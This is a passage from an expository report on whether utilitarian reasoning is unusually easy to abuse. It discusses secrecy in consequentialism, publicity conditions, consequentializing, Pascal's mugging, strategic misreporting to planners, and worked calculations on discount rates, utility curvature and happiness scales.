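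*Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), by de Lazari-Radek and Singer, defended Sidgwick against his critics. Its Polish version, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), gives an example for each part of his passage. In the first, if charity campaigners asked people to give away everything they could spare, most would ignore them, and some might grow cynical about ethics altogether. Asking for 10 per cent might raise far more. A utilitarian should then ask for that in public, give more, and privately tell an unusually committed friend to do the same. In the next, an officer teaches a selected group how to break terrorists psychologically, while ordering everyone else to treat prisoners humanely. In another, a general quietly excuses a deserter who has two small children and destroys the records, because the army would suffer if fathers learned that they could desert without punishment.

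The last example is a version of the case of a surgeon who can secretly kill one patient to save several. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that the killing would be right if the surgeon knew that nobody would ever find out and that success would not tempt him to do it again. They also think it would be wrong to recommend the act, even in private, and that real doctors, who never know such things, should probably be told never to consider it.

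But the surgeon has to judge for himself whether the conditions hold, and the rule is there to stop people who believe that they will never be caught and that they alone can be trusted with the exception. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the calculation. A dishonest official who hides his figures can tell himself, and anybody who finds out, that the public would only have misunderstood them. Sidgwick's doctrine therefore makes misuse easier, even if all his examples are sound.

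Williams objected to what secrecy does to relations between people. On Smart's view, whether to blame someone depends on whether the blame will do any good. But blame works mainly because the person blamed thinks the question is whether he deserves it. If everyone knew that the real test was usefulness, blame would lose some of its force, so the people who blame have to hide their reasons. Williams thought that utilitarians governing a society of non-utilitarians would likewise have to manipulate the public, and would very probably need coercion or severe political restrictions to stay in power. He compared Smart's utilitarians to colonial administrators, and later critics of Sidgwick took up the phrase "Government House utilitarianism".

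John Rawls turned this kind of unease into a requirement, the publicity condition. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he held that people should choose principles of justice on the assumption that everyone will know them and know that others accept them. Eggleston separates three versions of the condition. The weakest rules out a theory if it could ever require everybody to stop believing it. A stronger version rules out a theory if it could ever require even one person to stop. Rawls's version, the most demanding, adds that people must be able to acknowledge the theory to one another in public. Rawls thought the condition was reasonable to impose, but not that it followed from the meaning of "morality". He also did not use it to disqualify utilitarianism. He defined utilitarianism as a view about which principle should be society's public conception of justice, and kept it on his list of candidates.

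Eggleston argues against even the weakest version of the condition. He thinks it begs the question, because teaching or adopting a moral theory is an act like any other, and the condition forbids utilitarians to judge that act by its consequences. He also thinks almost every theory fails it. For example, a modest theory might require people to prevent disasters when they can do so with little sacrifice. If the only way to prevent a disaster would also cause everyone to stop believing the theory, the theory would still require people to prevent the disaster. Kant's theory fails too, if someone can avoid telling a lie only by doing something that makes all rational beings abandon Kant's ethics. A theory passes only if it makes preserving belief in itself a duty that outranks every other, including the duty not to kill innocent people, and nobody holds such a theory.

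This argument succeeds against publicity as an absolute test. It gives Sidgwick much less support, because Eggleston admits that his imaginary situations are unlikely to arise, whereas utilitarians can face choices about secrecy in real charities, armies and hospitals. A better test would be how much a theory's followers would have to hide in the world as it is. By that test, a Kantian who might have to give up openness to satisfy a far-fetched condition does better than a utilitarian who regularly has to decide how much of the truth about charity to tell the public.

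Utilitarians can meet the test by changing the theory. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), Hooker replies to de Lazari-Radek and Singer by defending rule consequentialism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. He holds that these rules must be suitable for teaching to children and for justifying one's conduct to others. No hospital could announce a rule that lets surgeons kill patients in secret, so a surgeon who does this acts wrongly even if nobody finds out. De Lazari-Radek and Singer keep the simpler theory and say that consequentialists have good reason to be open in most circumstances.

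Singer has been frank about this implication. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, a set of readings for a philosophy course, places Sidgwick's passage next to one from Singer's *One World* (2002), where Singer writes that we should advocate a milder morality if advocating a very demanding one would have worse results. The economist Bryan Caplan has since accused him of a "noble lie" for asking rich donors for less than his principles require. Whether or not that is fair, Singer's readers can't tell from his public advice what he thinks they ought to do. If a morality lets its advocates adjust their message in this way, it is harder to trust them even when they are telling the truth.

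### How much a clever defence is worth

Even someone who accepts utilitarianism has to decide whether to trust other people's utilitarian arguments. Buterin's November 2025 essay is mainly about this problem. He compares resistance to abuse with falsifiability in science and writes that "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing". We can't use a scientific theory that fits every possible observation to predict what we will observe. Similarly, if someone can produce a fine argument for an act whether or not the act is good, the argument is no evidence that the act is good.

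The comparison fits arguments better than it fits theories. Once the facts and the measure of well-being are fixed, utilitarianism rules out every available act except the best, so it is about as restrictive as a moral theory can be. The freedom that worries Buterin comes from choosing which facts and which measure to use.

How much a defence tells a listener depends on how often defences of that kind turn up for good acts and for bad ones. Take 1,000 proposals to do some harm for the greater good, and suppose that only 100 of them really would do good. Somebody produces a clever defence for 90 per cent of the good proposals and 60 per cent of the bad ones. The listener then hears 90 defences of good proposals and 540 defences of bad ones:

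90 ÷ (90 + 540) = about 14 per cent

Before hearing the defence, the listener should have given the proposal a 10 per cent chance of being good. The defence has raised that chance by only about four percentage points. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the defences of bad acts.

| Good acts with a defence | Bad acts with a defence | Chance the act is good, after hearing one |
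|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

The last row is the only one in which the arguments imply nothing, as Buterin put it. In the middle row, even the lack of a defence is evidence. If nobody can come up with one, only 10 good proposals remain against 360 bad ones, and the chance that a proposal is good falls below 3 per cent.

Choosing the inputs afterwards is one way to get from the top row towards the bottom. Suppose that a single calculation, with its inputs fixed in advance, favours 60 per cent of good acts and 20 per cent of bad ones. A favourable result then raises the chance that an act is good from 10 per cent to 25 per cent. Suppose instead that an advocate does the calculation four times, with a different time horizon or measure of well-being each time, and shows the listener only a result that favours the act. If the four attempts are independent,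 at least one will favour a bad act 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴) and a good act 97 per cent of the time. The chance that the act is good is then only about 15 per cent, so the listener has lost most of the information even though no calculation contained a mistake.

Given these numbers, a utilitarian should discount the argument. If a bad act of this kind does five times as much harm as a good one does good, acting has a positive expected value only when the chance that the act is good is above five in six. The chance is well below that in every row. Chappell argues similarly, without the arithmetic, that utilitarians should be very suspicious of any new claim that a terrible act serves the greater good, because most such claims in the past have been false.

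The same reasoning does not justify ignoring utilitarian arguments in general. If half of a council's proposals are good, the defence in the middle row raises the chance that a given proposal is good from 50 per cent to 60, which may be enough to choose a clinic over a flood wall. The arguments are weakest for kinds of acts that usually turn out badly, such as killing, torture or fraud.

Buterin therefore objects to weighing consequences case by case, not to utilitarianism as a whole. His reason is that someone who already wants a conclusion can nearly always find a chain of effects that leads to it. He recommends firm principles that clever reasoning can't override, and he defends them on rule-utilitarian grounds, that is, by the good they do when people keep to them. Utilitarians themselves could thus raise much of the objection that this report examines.

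Rules resist abuse only if people can't easily rewrite them. Smart, drawing on work by the philosopher David Lyons, argued that whenever breaking a rule would do good, a rule utilitarian has a reason to change it to "keep the rule, except in circumstances like these". If people add every exception that would do good, they reach the same verdicts as someone who calculates case by case, and anyone who wants a particular verdict can ask for an exception. Smart took this as a reason to give up rule utilitarianism, since he saw no point in keeping a rule when breaking it would do more good. For Buterin's purposes, the same argument is a reason to keep the rules few and simple and to accept that they will sometimes give the wrong answer.

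### How easily people misuse the rivals

Mill also argued in chapter 2 that every moral doctrine with conflicting considerations gives people excuses. He admitted that utilitarians may be tempted to treat their own case as an exception, but said the same of anyone who recognises more than one duty. He thought utilitarians at least had a common standard for settling conflicts between duties, while others had none and could choose whichever duty suited them.

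The most notorious example is Adolf Eichmann's appeal to Kant. Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, told Israeli police that he had lived his whole life by Kant's moral precepts. Hannah Arendt reported in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) that when a judge pressed him about this at his trial, he stated roughly correctly Kant's principle that we should act only on rules that could become laws for everyone. He then admitted that he had stopped living by it once he was charged with carrying out the "Final Solution". Arendt thought he had instead distorted it into a duty to act as the lawgiver would wish.

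This shows that a murderer can appeal to Kant, but not that Kant's theory makes such appeals easy. The appeal failed after a few questions, because anybody who knew the principle could see that genocide violated it. To expose a false utilitarian calculation, by contrast, a judge would need to know what the consequences would be.

Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher and fierce opponent of consequentialism, supplied a better example. Under the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause a harm that he foresees but doesn't intend. A doctor can give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve the pain, knowing it may shorten the patient's life. In "War and Murder" (1961), Anscombe complained that Catholics had repeatedly abused the doctrine by treating intention as a little speech that people make to themselves. On that view, a servant could hold the ladder for his burglar master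 if he told himself he was only trying to keep his job, and a pilot who bombed a city could decide that the inhabitants' deaths were accidental. Anscombe called this abuse "the corruption of Catholic thought", but she still thought the doctrine indispensable.

The person who wants the verdict chooses how to describe the intention here, just as they would choose the utility function in a dishonest calculation, and outsiders can't easily check the description. Kant's principle has a similar gap. In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), Anscombe argued that it is useless without a way to decide which descriptions of an act are relevant. For example, asking whether everyone could lie will give a different answer from asking whether everyone could lie in precisely the liar's circumstances.

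Rival ethical theories have had secret doctrines too. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite the Catholic idea of mental reservation, on which a misleading statement is not a lie if the speaker silently adds words that make it true. One medical ethics textbook recommended this to doctors and nurses, though it works only on patients who haven't heard of it. The textbook advised telling a worried patient with a fever that his temperature was normal today, while silently adding that it was normal for someone in his condition.

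People who appeal to none of these theories can be vaguer still. Buterin's own examples of easily abused arguments include the claim that something should be illegal because it damages society's "moral fabric". Someone who makes that argument for banning a film need not name anyone it will harm, whereas a utilitarian has to, and others can then look for the harm. Chappell adds that less demanding moralities make it easy to justify doing nothing, for example about global poverty. Such misuse seldom looks like an atrocity, so critics tend to leave it out of the comparison.

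These cases refute the idea that only utilitarians can reason their way to whatever they want. They can't show that utilitarianism is no worse than other theories, because a list of examples doesn't show how often a determined person succeeds with each one. A fair comparison would give the same proposals, some good and some bad, to people with the same incentive to defend them, and have each person argue from a different moral theory. Followers who know each theory well and have no stake in the result would then judge which defences it supports. The comparison would also have to weigh how much harm the successful defences did, since excusing one massacre is worse than excusing many lies.

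It would also have to count the good acts that each theory blocks. Followers of a strict morality might be able to defend only 10 per cent of good proposals and 1 per cent of bad ones. Of the 1,000 proposals in the example, they would approve 10 good ones and 9 bad ones. A proposal they could defend would have a 53 per cent chance of being good, up from 10 per cent, which is better than in any row of the table. But they would also reject 90 good proposals. A morality can always become harder to abuse by permitting less, but whether that is an improvement depends on what people would have done with the permissions.

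## Formal results on what can be justified by choosing a scale of value

The abusability objection starts from the premise that people can use utilitarian reasoning to support nearly any conclusion. This is nearly true of consequentialism in general, because anyone free to rank outcomes however they like can make any act come out best. Classical utilitarianism is much less flexible because it ties the ranking to people's well-being, but it leaves several inputs open. Someone can also manipulate the result by giving a false number to an honest person doing the calculation.

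### Turning a ban on lying into consequentialism

Philosophers can take a theory that rejects consequentialism and build a consequentialist theory that permits exactly the same acts. They call this "consequentializing". The philosopher James Dreier described the method in 1993, and Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that it works for any plausible theory. It has four steps:

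1. List the acts that the original theory permits and forbids.
2. Describe each outcome so that it includes the act itself as well as the act's effects.
3. Rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcomes of the forbidden alternatives.
4. Tell people to bring about the highest-ranked outcome they can.

Suppose Anna could raise other people's well-being by 150 units by telling a lie, but an absolute ban on lying forbids it. A consequentialist who deducts 100 units for each lie would tell her to lie. If the penalty were 1,000 units, she should still lie for a gain of 1,001. To reproduce the ban, a consequentialist has to rank every outcome in which Anna lies below every outcome in which she doesn't, however much well-being each contains. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes this as giving her lies infinite disvalue.

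This still isn't enough if the ranking counts everybody's lies as equally bad. Suppose Anna could tell one lie that would stop Ben and Carl from telling one each. Two lies are worse than one, so the ranking would favour her lie, but the ban forbids it. Anna therefore needs a ranking on which her own lies are worse than other people's, and Ben needs a different one on which his are. If the ban also forbids Anna to lie today to avoid telling five lies next week, her ranking must treat today's lie as worse than all five. Schroeder points out that opponents of consequentialism may reasonably find such a scale of value hard to believe.

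A deontologist and a consequentialist who used these rankings would agree about every act. Dreier thinks they would differ only in notation, like two people who give the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Schroeder disagrees, because a moral theory should also explain why acts are wrong, and their explanations would differ. Somebody who wants an excuse cares less about the explanation than about whether the theory permits the act.

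People can do the same with other theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* shows how to "Kantianize" utilitarianism. It starts from the Kantian view that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity, then adds that an act shows such respect if and only if it produces the most pleasure. This gives a Kantian theory with utilitarian verdicts. A believer could derive the same verdicts from God's will by adding that God wants us to maximise pleasure. "The good" is no more flexible than "respect" or "God's will" if speakers may define these terms as they please.

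### How far the method reaches

Dreier and Portmore allow each person a separate ranking. In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown asks what happens if everyone has to use the same one, for every choice. He proves that a theory fits a single shared ranking only if it meets three conditions:

- It gives everyone the same verdicts on the same set of possible outcomes.
- It always permits at least one option.
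- If it permits one outcome and forbids another when both are available, it never permits the forbidden one while the other is still available.

The ban on lying gives different people different verdicts. If Anna and Ben each had to choose between a world where only Anna lies and a world where only Ben does, each would have to choose the one where the other lies. Some strict theories also leave people with no permitted option. One might forbid both lying and betraying a secret, even when someone asks Anna a question that she can't answer or avoid without doing one of them. A ranking can't reproduce that verdict, because any finite list of ranked outcomes has at least one at the top.

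Brown's example of a theory that fails the last condition is "satisficing" utilitarianism, on which an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the well-being that the best option would.

| Available totals of well-being | Minimum acceptable | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120, 100 | 80 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100, 80 | 60 |

In the top row, the outcome worth 100 is acceptable and the one worth 80 isn't, so a ranking would have to put 100 above 80. No single ranking can also fit the bottom row, where both are acceptable and so would have to be ranked level.

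Philosophers have disputed each of these limits. Brown grants that two real people may never face exactly the same set of possible worlds. If they never do, the demand for identical verdicts excludes nothing. In *Agent-neutral deontology* (2011), Dougherty argues that some versions of deontology don't need separate rankings for different people. In *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* (2020), Jussi Suikkanen offers at least five ways to handle theories that sometimes forbid every option. One proposal is a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that whatever a person chooses, another option ranks higher. Brown rejects circular rankings. He regards the limits as good for consequentialism, because a view that could match every moral theory would be empty.

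These limits don't stop a person from defending a single act, because some ranking always puts the favoured outcome first. They apply only when people have to use the same ranking again. Suppose a town council compares a clinic, a flood wall and a park, and declares the clinic acceptable but not the wall. Six months later it compares the clinic, the wall and a bus service, and declares the wall acceptable. If the facts have not changed, no single ranking gives both answers, and a critic can point this out without knowing what the council values. If any feature of an outcome may affect its rank, the council can reply that a wall built in autumn is a different outcome from one built in spring. If only well-being may affect rank, the council has to show that the delay changed somebody's well-being.

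### What classical utilitarianism fixes and leaves open

Classical utilitarianism ranks outcomes only by the total of everyone's well-being, with each person's well-being weighted equally. If one policy gives three people 5 units each and another gives them 9, 9 and −10, the totals are 15 and 8. A classical utilitarian cannot defend the second policy by saying that the two winners matter more, or that the loser belongs to the wrong nation or religion. This excludes many of the justifications that people have given for atrocities.

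But someone still has to supply the numbers, and the theory leaves four matters open.

One such choice is the account of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bentham's pleasure-only utilitarianism would require us to lobotomise people if they then enjoyed simple pleasures enough to raise the total amount of pleasure. A utilitarian who counts preferences could object that the patients don't want the operation. Mill held that intellectual pleasures are better in kind than bodily ones, so that no amount of bodily pleasure could equal a sufficient amount of intellectual pleasure. This protects people from the lobotomy, but an advocate who persuades a council that opera is a higher pleasure and football a lower one may be able to justify closing any number of football pitches to pay for an opera house.

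The theory also leaves open how to compare one person's gains with another's. Suppose the clinic would raise Jones by 6 on a scale of Jones's own preferences, and the wall would raise Smith by 4 on Smith's. If one unit of Smith's scale is worth *k* units of Jones's, the wall is better when *k* is above 1.5. Giving people equal weight doesn't determine *k*, because it applies only once both gains are on a common scale. Brown considers what would remain of utilitarianism if such comparisons were meaningless. It could reject an option only when another was better for somebody and worse for nobody, so it would give no basis for choosing between the clinic and the wall.

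Utilitarians also disagree about how to count people who may or may not exist. For example, one future might have 1,000 people at 80 units of wellbeing each, and another 2,000 people at 50 each. Some utilitarians would choose the second because its total is greater, 100,000 against 80,000. Others think that adding happy people does not make the world better, or that the average matters rather than the total. An advocate for a housing policy, or for a ban on contraception, could get opposite results by switching between these views.

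Finally, the theory doesn't supply probabilities, such as the engineer's figure for the flood.

These gaps leave real room for abuse, but less than an unrestricted ranking does. Suppose an official wants to take 40 years of healthy life from one person to give 1,000 others about nine hours each, or roughly one year in total. To justify this by adjusting how benefits are compared between people, the official would have to count the winners' gains at more than 40 times their apparent value. The more the harm exceeds the benefit, the more extreme the multiplier its defender needs. An advocate who can't defend such a multiplier openly may do better to invent a benefit large enough to outweigh the harm, or to rely on numbers that other people report.

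### False reports to an honest planner

Suppose a planner asks people how much they would gain from each of two projects and chooses the one with the higher total. Dora would gain 10 from project X, while Ed and Fay would gain 4 each from project Y.

| | Total for X | Total for Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | X |
| Ed reports 40 | 10 | 40 + 4 = 44 | Y |

Ed's lie gains him 4 and lowers the group's true total from 10 to 8. Dora could respond by claiming 100, and Fay by claiming 1,000.

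If the planner limited every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, Dora would give X a 10 and Y a 0, while Ed and Fay would each do the reverse. Y would win by 20 to 10. The planner would still choose the wrong project and would learn only how many people preferred each one, as with a show of hands.

Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, prove that when nobody can pay or receive money, dictatorship is the only efficient rule under which everybody does best by being honest about their utilities. A rule is efficient if no other rule would give somebody a higher expected payoff without giving anybody a lower one. The efficient rules are those that choose the option with the highest weighted sum of people's utilities, and dictatorship gives one person all the weight. The result holds for any number of people and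 options, provided that every combination of utilities is possible.

The proof starts from the fact that, under such a rule, overstating the value of your favourite option or understating that of your least favourite can never make you worse off. Unless one person has all the weight, at least two people share it, so at least one of them has no more than half. There is always some chance that the others' scores will be close enough for that person to change the result by exaggerating, so honesty is not that person's best strategy.

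A better-known result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, is about voting. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) explains that it covers elections with at least three candidates, any of whom could win, under a rule that doesn't use chance. If no voter can ever gain by lying about their preferences, the rule must be a dictatorship. The theorem doesn't explain Ed's lie, since he had only two options. With two options, a simple majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie, although it doesn't take into account that Dora cares more. Ed could gain by lying because the planner tried to measure how strongly people felt. The theorem shows that with three or more options, giving up on measuring strength of feeling doesn't remove the incentive to lie, so this kind of manipulation isn't unique to utilitarian planning.

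Planners have partial remedies. They can charge people for changing the result. Ed's lie leaves Dora 10 worse off and Fay 4 better off, so he would owe 6, more than the 4 he gains. But this requires a way to convert well-being into money, and a rich person would find the charge easier to pay. Planners can also link many decisions. If residents vote on 100 projects and can give only a few top scores, they have a reason to save them for the projects they care about most. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a proof by Jackson and Sonnenschein that linking decisions can come close to an efficient result. Planners can also use evidence that is harder to fake, such as hospital records, instead of asking people what they would gain.

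### Pascal's mugging

A manipulator can do more with a tiny probability than Ed did with an exaggerated score. In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and tries to persuade the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, named the problem in 2007.

The mugger first offers to return the next day with a multiple of the wallet's contents. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at about one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the value. Pascal refuses, since he doubts that the mugger has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely Pascal thinks it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a million billion). Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day and thinks that twice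 as many happy days are always twice as good. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion:

(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days of expected gain

Pascal hands over the wallet.

The mugger wins because he names the reward after hearing the probability. If a person puts the chance at *p* and would lose *c* by paying, any promised reward greater than *c* ÷ *p* is enough. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger would only have had to promise more. Pascal is thinking of his own happiness, but a utilitarian faces the same problem with other people's happiness, which the mugger touches on when he mentions some orphans.

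Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every alternative to expected value has its own drawbacks. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by 10 and reduces its probability by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket would give 10^50,000 years if it worked, but the chance of that is less than one in 10²¹, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

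There are three ways to respond. A "reckless" person accepts every trade and ends up exchanging a certain good for almost no chance of a vast one. A "timid" person refuses one of the trades, even though it offers an enormous improvement for a tiny extra risk. A third person could say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This means giving up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

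Standard utilitarianism is reckless. It counts saving two lives as twice as good as saving one, and so on without limit, so however small the chance of success, some number of lives would make it worth taking. Beckstead and Thomas point out that reckless theories have trouble even without a mugger. Consider a gamble with a half chance of 2 units of value, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and you would swap any prize you won for another go. Reckless people would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. A civilisation that thought this way might devote nearly all its resources to research into infinite happiness, when it could have used them to build a very good society.

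A person could avoid the mugging by putting an upper limit on value. If no reward can be worth more than a million happy days to Pascal, a one in 10 quadrillion chance of any reward is worth less than a billionth of a happy day. But limiting total value means giving up simple addition, one of the three things that classical utilitarianism fixes. It also makes the value of helping people depend on how well things have gone elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas observe that if life in remote galaxies had already brought the universe close to the limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would hardly matter. Someone who wants to deny help can exploit this by claiming that the world is already about as good as it can get.

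Another reply is to ignore very small chances, such as those below one in 100,000. The simplest version of this rule fails because people can divide any likely event into unlikely ones. A 50 per cent chance of ten happy years consists of countless slightly different futures, each with a minute probability. Beckstead and Thomas improve the rule by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range. Even then, saving one life with a probability just above the threshold beats saving any number of lives with a probability just below it. People can also exploit the threshold. If 1,000 factories each run a one-in-a-million risk of a deadly explosion, every owner can ignore the danger, although the chance of at least one explosion is about one in 1,000.

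Pascal became more sceptical as the mugger offered more money, because the mugger was less likely to have 20,000 livres than 100. The philosopher Peter Baumann suggests that he should do the same with happy days. If the chance of receiving *N* days is never more than 1 in 100*N*, the expected gain is never more than a hundredth of a day, so no promise can be large enough. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a blog post, objects that someone with magical powers could produce a quadrillion days as easily as ten, so the size of the promise shouldn't affect its credibility. But size does seem to matter, because a mugger who raises his offer until the calculation favours accepting it is behaving as a liar would, which is evidence against him. It is harder to show that this evidence must always grow as fast as the promise does.

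Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, keep the standard theory of expected value and propose a "many muggers" response. They model it on an objection to Pascal's argument for believing in God, which is that other possible gods might reward different conduct. Similarly, Pascal might think some other stranger is just as likely to reward him for keeping his wallet as the mugger is to reward him for handing it over. The response helps only if he has no reason to think one of these fantastic possibilities more likely than the other.

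Scepticism about large numbers is less useful when the numbers are reasonable. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger appeals to the future of humanity instead of magic. If the Earth remains habitable for a billion years, with a billion people alive at a time and lives of about a century, ten quadrillion people could still be born. Pascal can check the astronomy and the arithmetic. Suppose someone tells him that a donation would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a quadrillion. The expected benefit is ten lives, but nobody could check the claim, because a change in risk that small is impossible to measure.

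## Worked calculations: utility function, time horizon and discount rate

Few official calculations involve quadrillions of happy days, but an advocate can often reverse the verdict of an ordinary one by modestly changing the utility function, the time horizon or the discount rate. The advocate can change the result more when the effects are further in the future. For a benefit 30 years away, the highest and lowest discount rates that most experts find acceptable give present values that differ by a factor of less than two. The factor is seven at 100 years and in the thousands at 500 years.

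### What extra money is worth

Suppose a council can give £1,000 to someone who lives on £10,000 a year, or £3,000 to someone who lives on £50,000. Counting money, the second gift is three times as good. But most utilitarians think that extra money does less good the more a person already has. A common way to allow for this is logarithmic utility, on which every 1 per cent rise in income does the same amount of good, whoever receives it:

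- poorer person: ln(11,000 ÷ 10,000) = 0.095
- richer person: ln(53,000 ÷ 50,000) = 0.058

The smaller gift now does about 1.6 times as much good as the larger one.

Economists use η (eta) for the rate at which extra money loses value as income rises. If η is 0, an extra pound does everyone the same good. If η is 1, which gives logarithmic utility, an extra pound does half as much good for someone with twice the income. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

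| η | Good done by the £1,000, as a multiple of the good done by the £3,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 8.0 |

The ranking flips when η is about 0.69. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, asked economists who had published on discounting what value they would recommend. The median was 1 and the mean 1.35, though answers ranged from 0 to 5. Earlier work pointed to a range of 0.5 to 4. An advocate for the richer person would therefore have to justify a value from the very bottom of that range. The size of the poorer person's advantage is much less certain. If it cost five times as much to get the money to the poorer person, the ranking would favour the richer person with η at 1 and the poorer person with η at 2.

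### Stretching a happiness scale

Researchers could in principle estimate η by asking people on different incomes how happy they are, but the answers would rank people without showing how much happier one is than another. Suppose two residents of one town both rate their happiness at 5 out of 10, while two residents of another give ratings of 2 and 9. The second town has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. But if the true difference in happiness between a 2 and a 5 is twice the three points between the ratings, the 2 should be −1, and the second town's average falls to 4 even though the four people are still in the same order.

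*The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and, in all nine, rejected the conditions needed to rank groups by average happiness without further assumptions. The paper's 2016 version ranked 57 countries. On the usual assumption that happiness follows a bell curve, Ghana came fourth. When Bond and Lang assumed that unhappy people differ from one another much more than happy people do, Ghana fell to 55th and New Zealand came first. When they assumed the opposite, Ghana came first. Richer countries were happier on one assumption and less happy on the other, so a supporter and an opponent of economic growth could both cite the same survey. Only one finding they tested, that married people are happier than people who have never married, held on every scale they considered plausible.

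Kaiser and Vendrik's reply, *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, argues that such reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly, and that the evidence suggests they space their answers roughly equally. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) tested this by asking 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to move sliders to show how far apart they had meant the points on a life satisfaction scale to be. On a measure where 0 means equal spacing and 1 means a single step covers the entire scale, the average was about 0.17.

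Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 published papers on well-being. They could reverse about a quarter of the results with a plausible amount of stretching, and about 60 per cent with unlimited stretching. So most findings about whether something makes people happier or less happy hold under plausible stretching. Findings about the size of the effect are weaker. For example, the amount of extra income that would make up for losing a job varied substantially even with plausible stretching. Utilitarians need figures of this kind because a council choosing between a job scheme and a tax cut usually knows already that both would do some good, and has to work out which would do more.

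Response times might recover some of the information missing from the answer scale, as *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) proposed, because people tend to answer faster when their feelings are far from the borderline between two answers. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) applied this method to income. It clearly rejected the hypothesis that extra money adds more happiness as people get richer, but could not reject the hypothesis that it adds less. This fits a positive η, but doesn't show whether η is above 0.69.

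### A loss now and a gain every year

Suppose a policy lowers well-being by 100 units now and raises it by 2 units a year, starting next year. Without discounting, it breaks even after 50 years. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, next year's gain counts as 2 ÷ 1.01, the following year's as 2 ÷ 1.01², and so on, and the policy takes about 70 years to break even. At 3 per cent it never does, because the gains add up to at most 2 ÷ 0.03, or about 67 units, even if they last for ever.

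| Discount rate | Gains over 30 years | Over 60 years | Over 100 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 120 | 200 | no limit |
| 1% | 52 | 90 | 126 | 200 |
| 2% | 45 | 70 | 86 | 100 |
| 3% | 39 | 55 | 63 | 67 |

With a 30-year horizon, the policy fails at every discount rate. With a 60-year horizon, it passes only at a zero discount rate, and with a 100-year horizon it also passes at 1 per cent. Anyone who chooses the horizon and discount rate after seeing the table can therefore get either verdict.

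A discount rate also limits how much harm a permanent benefit can justify. At 1 per cent, a benefit that lasts for ever counts for at most 100 times its yearly amount, and at 3 per cent for at most 33 times. With no discount rate and no cut-off, there is no limit. A ruler could then defend killing thousands of people by claiming that their deaths would make later generations slightly happier for ever. Critics would have to show that the gain would not last or would not happen at all, because any yearly gain, however small, would eventually outweigh the deaths.

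Discounting has its largest effect on single benefits in the distant future. A benefit of 1,000,000 in 100 years counts today as:

- about 370,000 at 1 per cent
- 138,000 at 2 per cent
- 52,000 at 3 per cent
- 1,150 at 7 per cent

Governments do use discount rates this far apart. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) reports that official American guidance changed from 3 and 7 per cent to 2 per cent in 2023, then back to 3 and 7 per cent in 2025.

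### The Ramsey equation

Economists often build a discount rate from an equation named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published a theory of saving in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for money, and δ (delta) is pure time preference. The last term multiplies η by g, the yearly growth in average consumption per person. If people get 2 per cent richer each year and η is 1, an extra pound does about 2 per cent less good with each year, so the analyst discounts it by that much.

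If people will be poorer in future, g is negative and the last term lowers the discount rate. With no pure time preference, an η of 1 and consumption shrinking by 1 per cent a year, the discount rate is −1 per cent. A benefit of 1,000,000 in 100 years would then count as 2.7 million today.

The best-known dispute over these numbers is between two economists who studied climate change. Nicholas Stern led a review for the British government, and William Nordhaus of Yale built one of the main models of the costs of warming. Their rates are usually broken down as follows:

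- Stern: 0.1 + (1 × 1.3) = 1.4 per cent
- Nordhaus: 1.5 + (2 × 2) = 5.5 per cent

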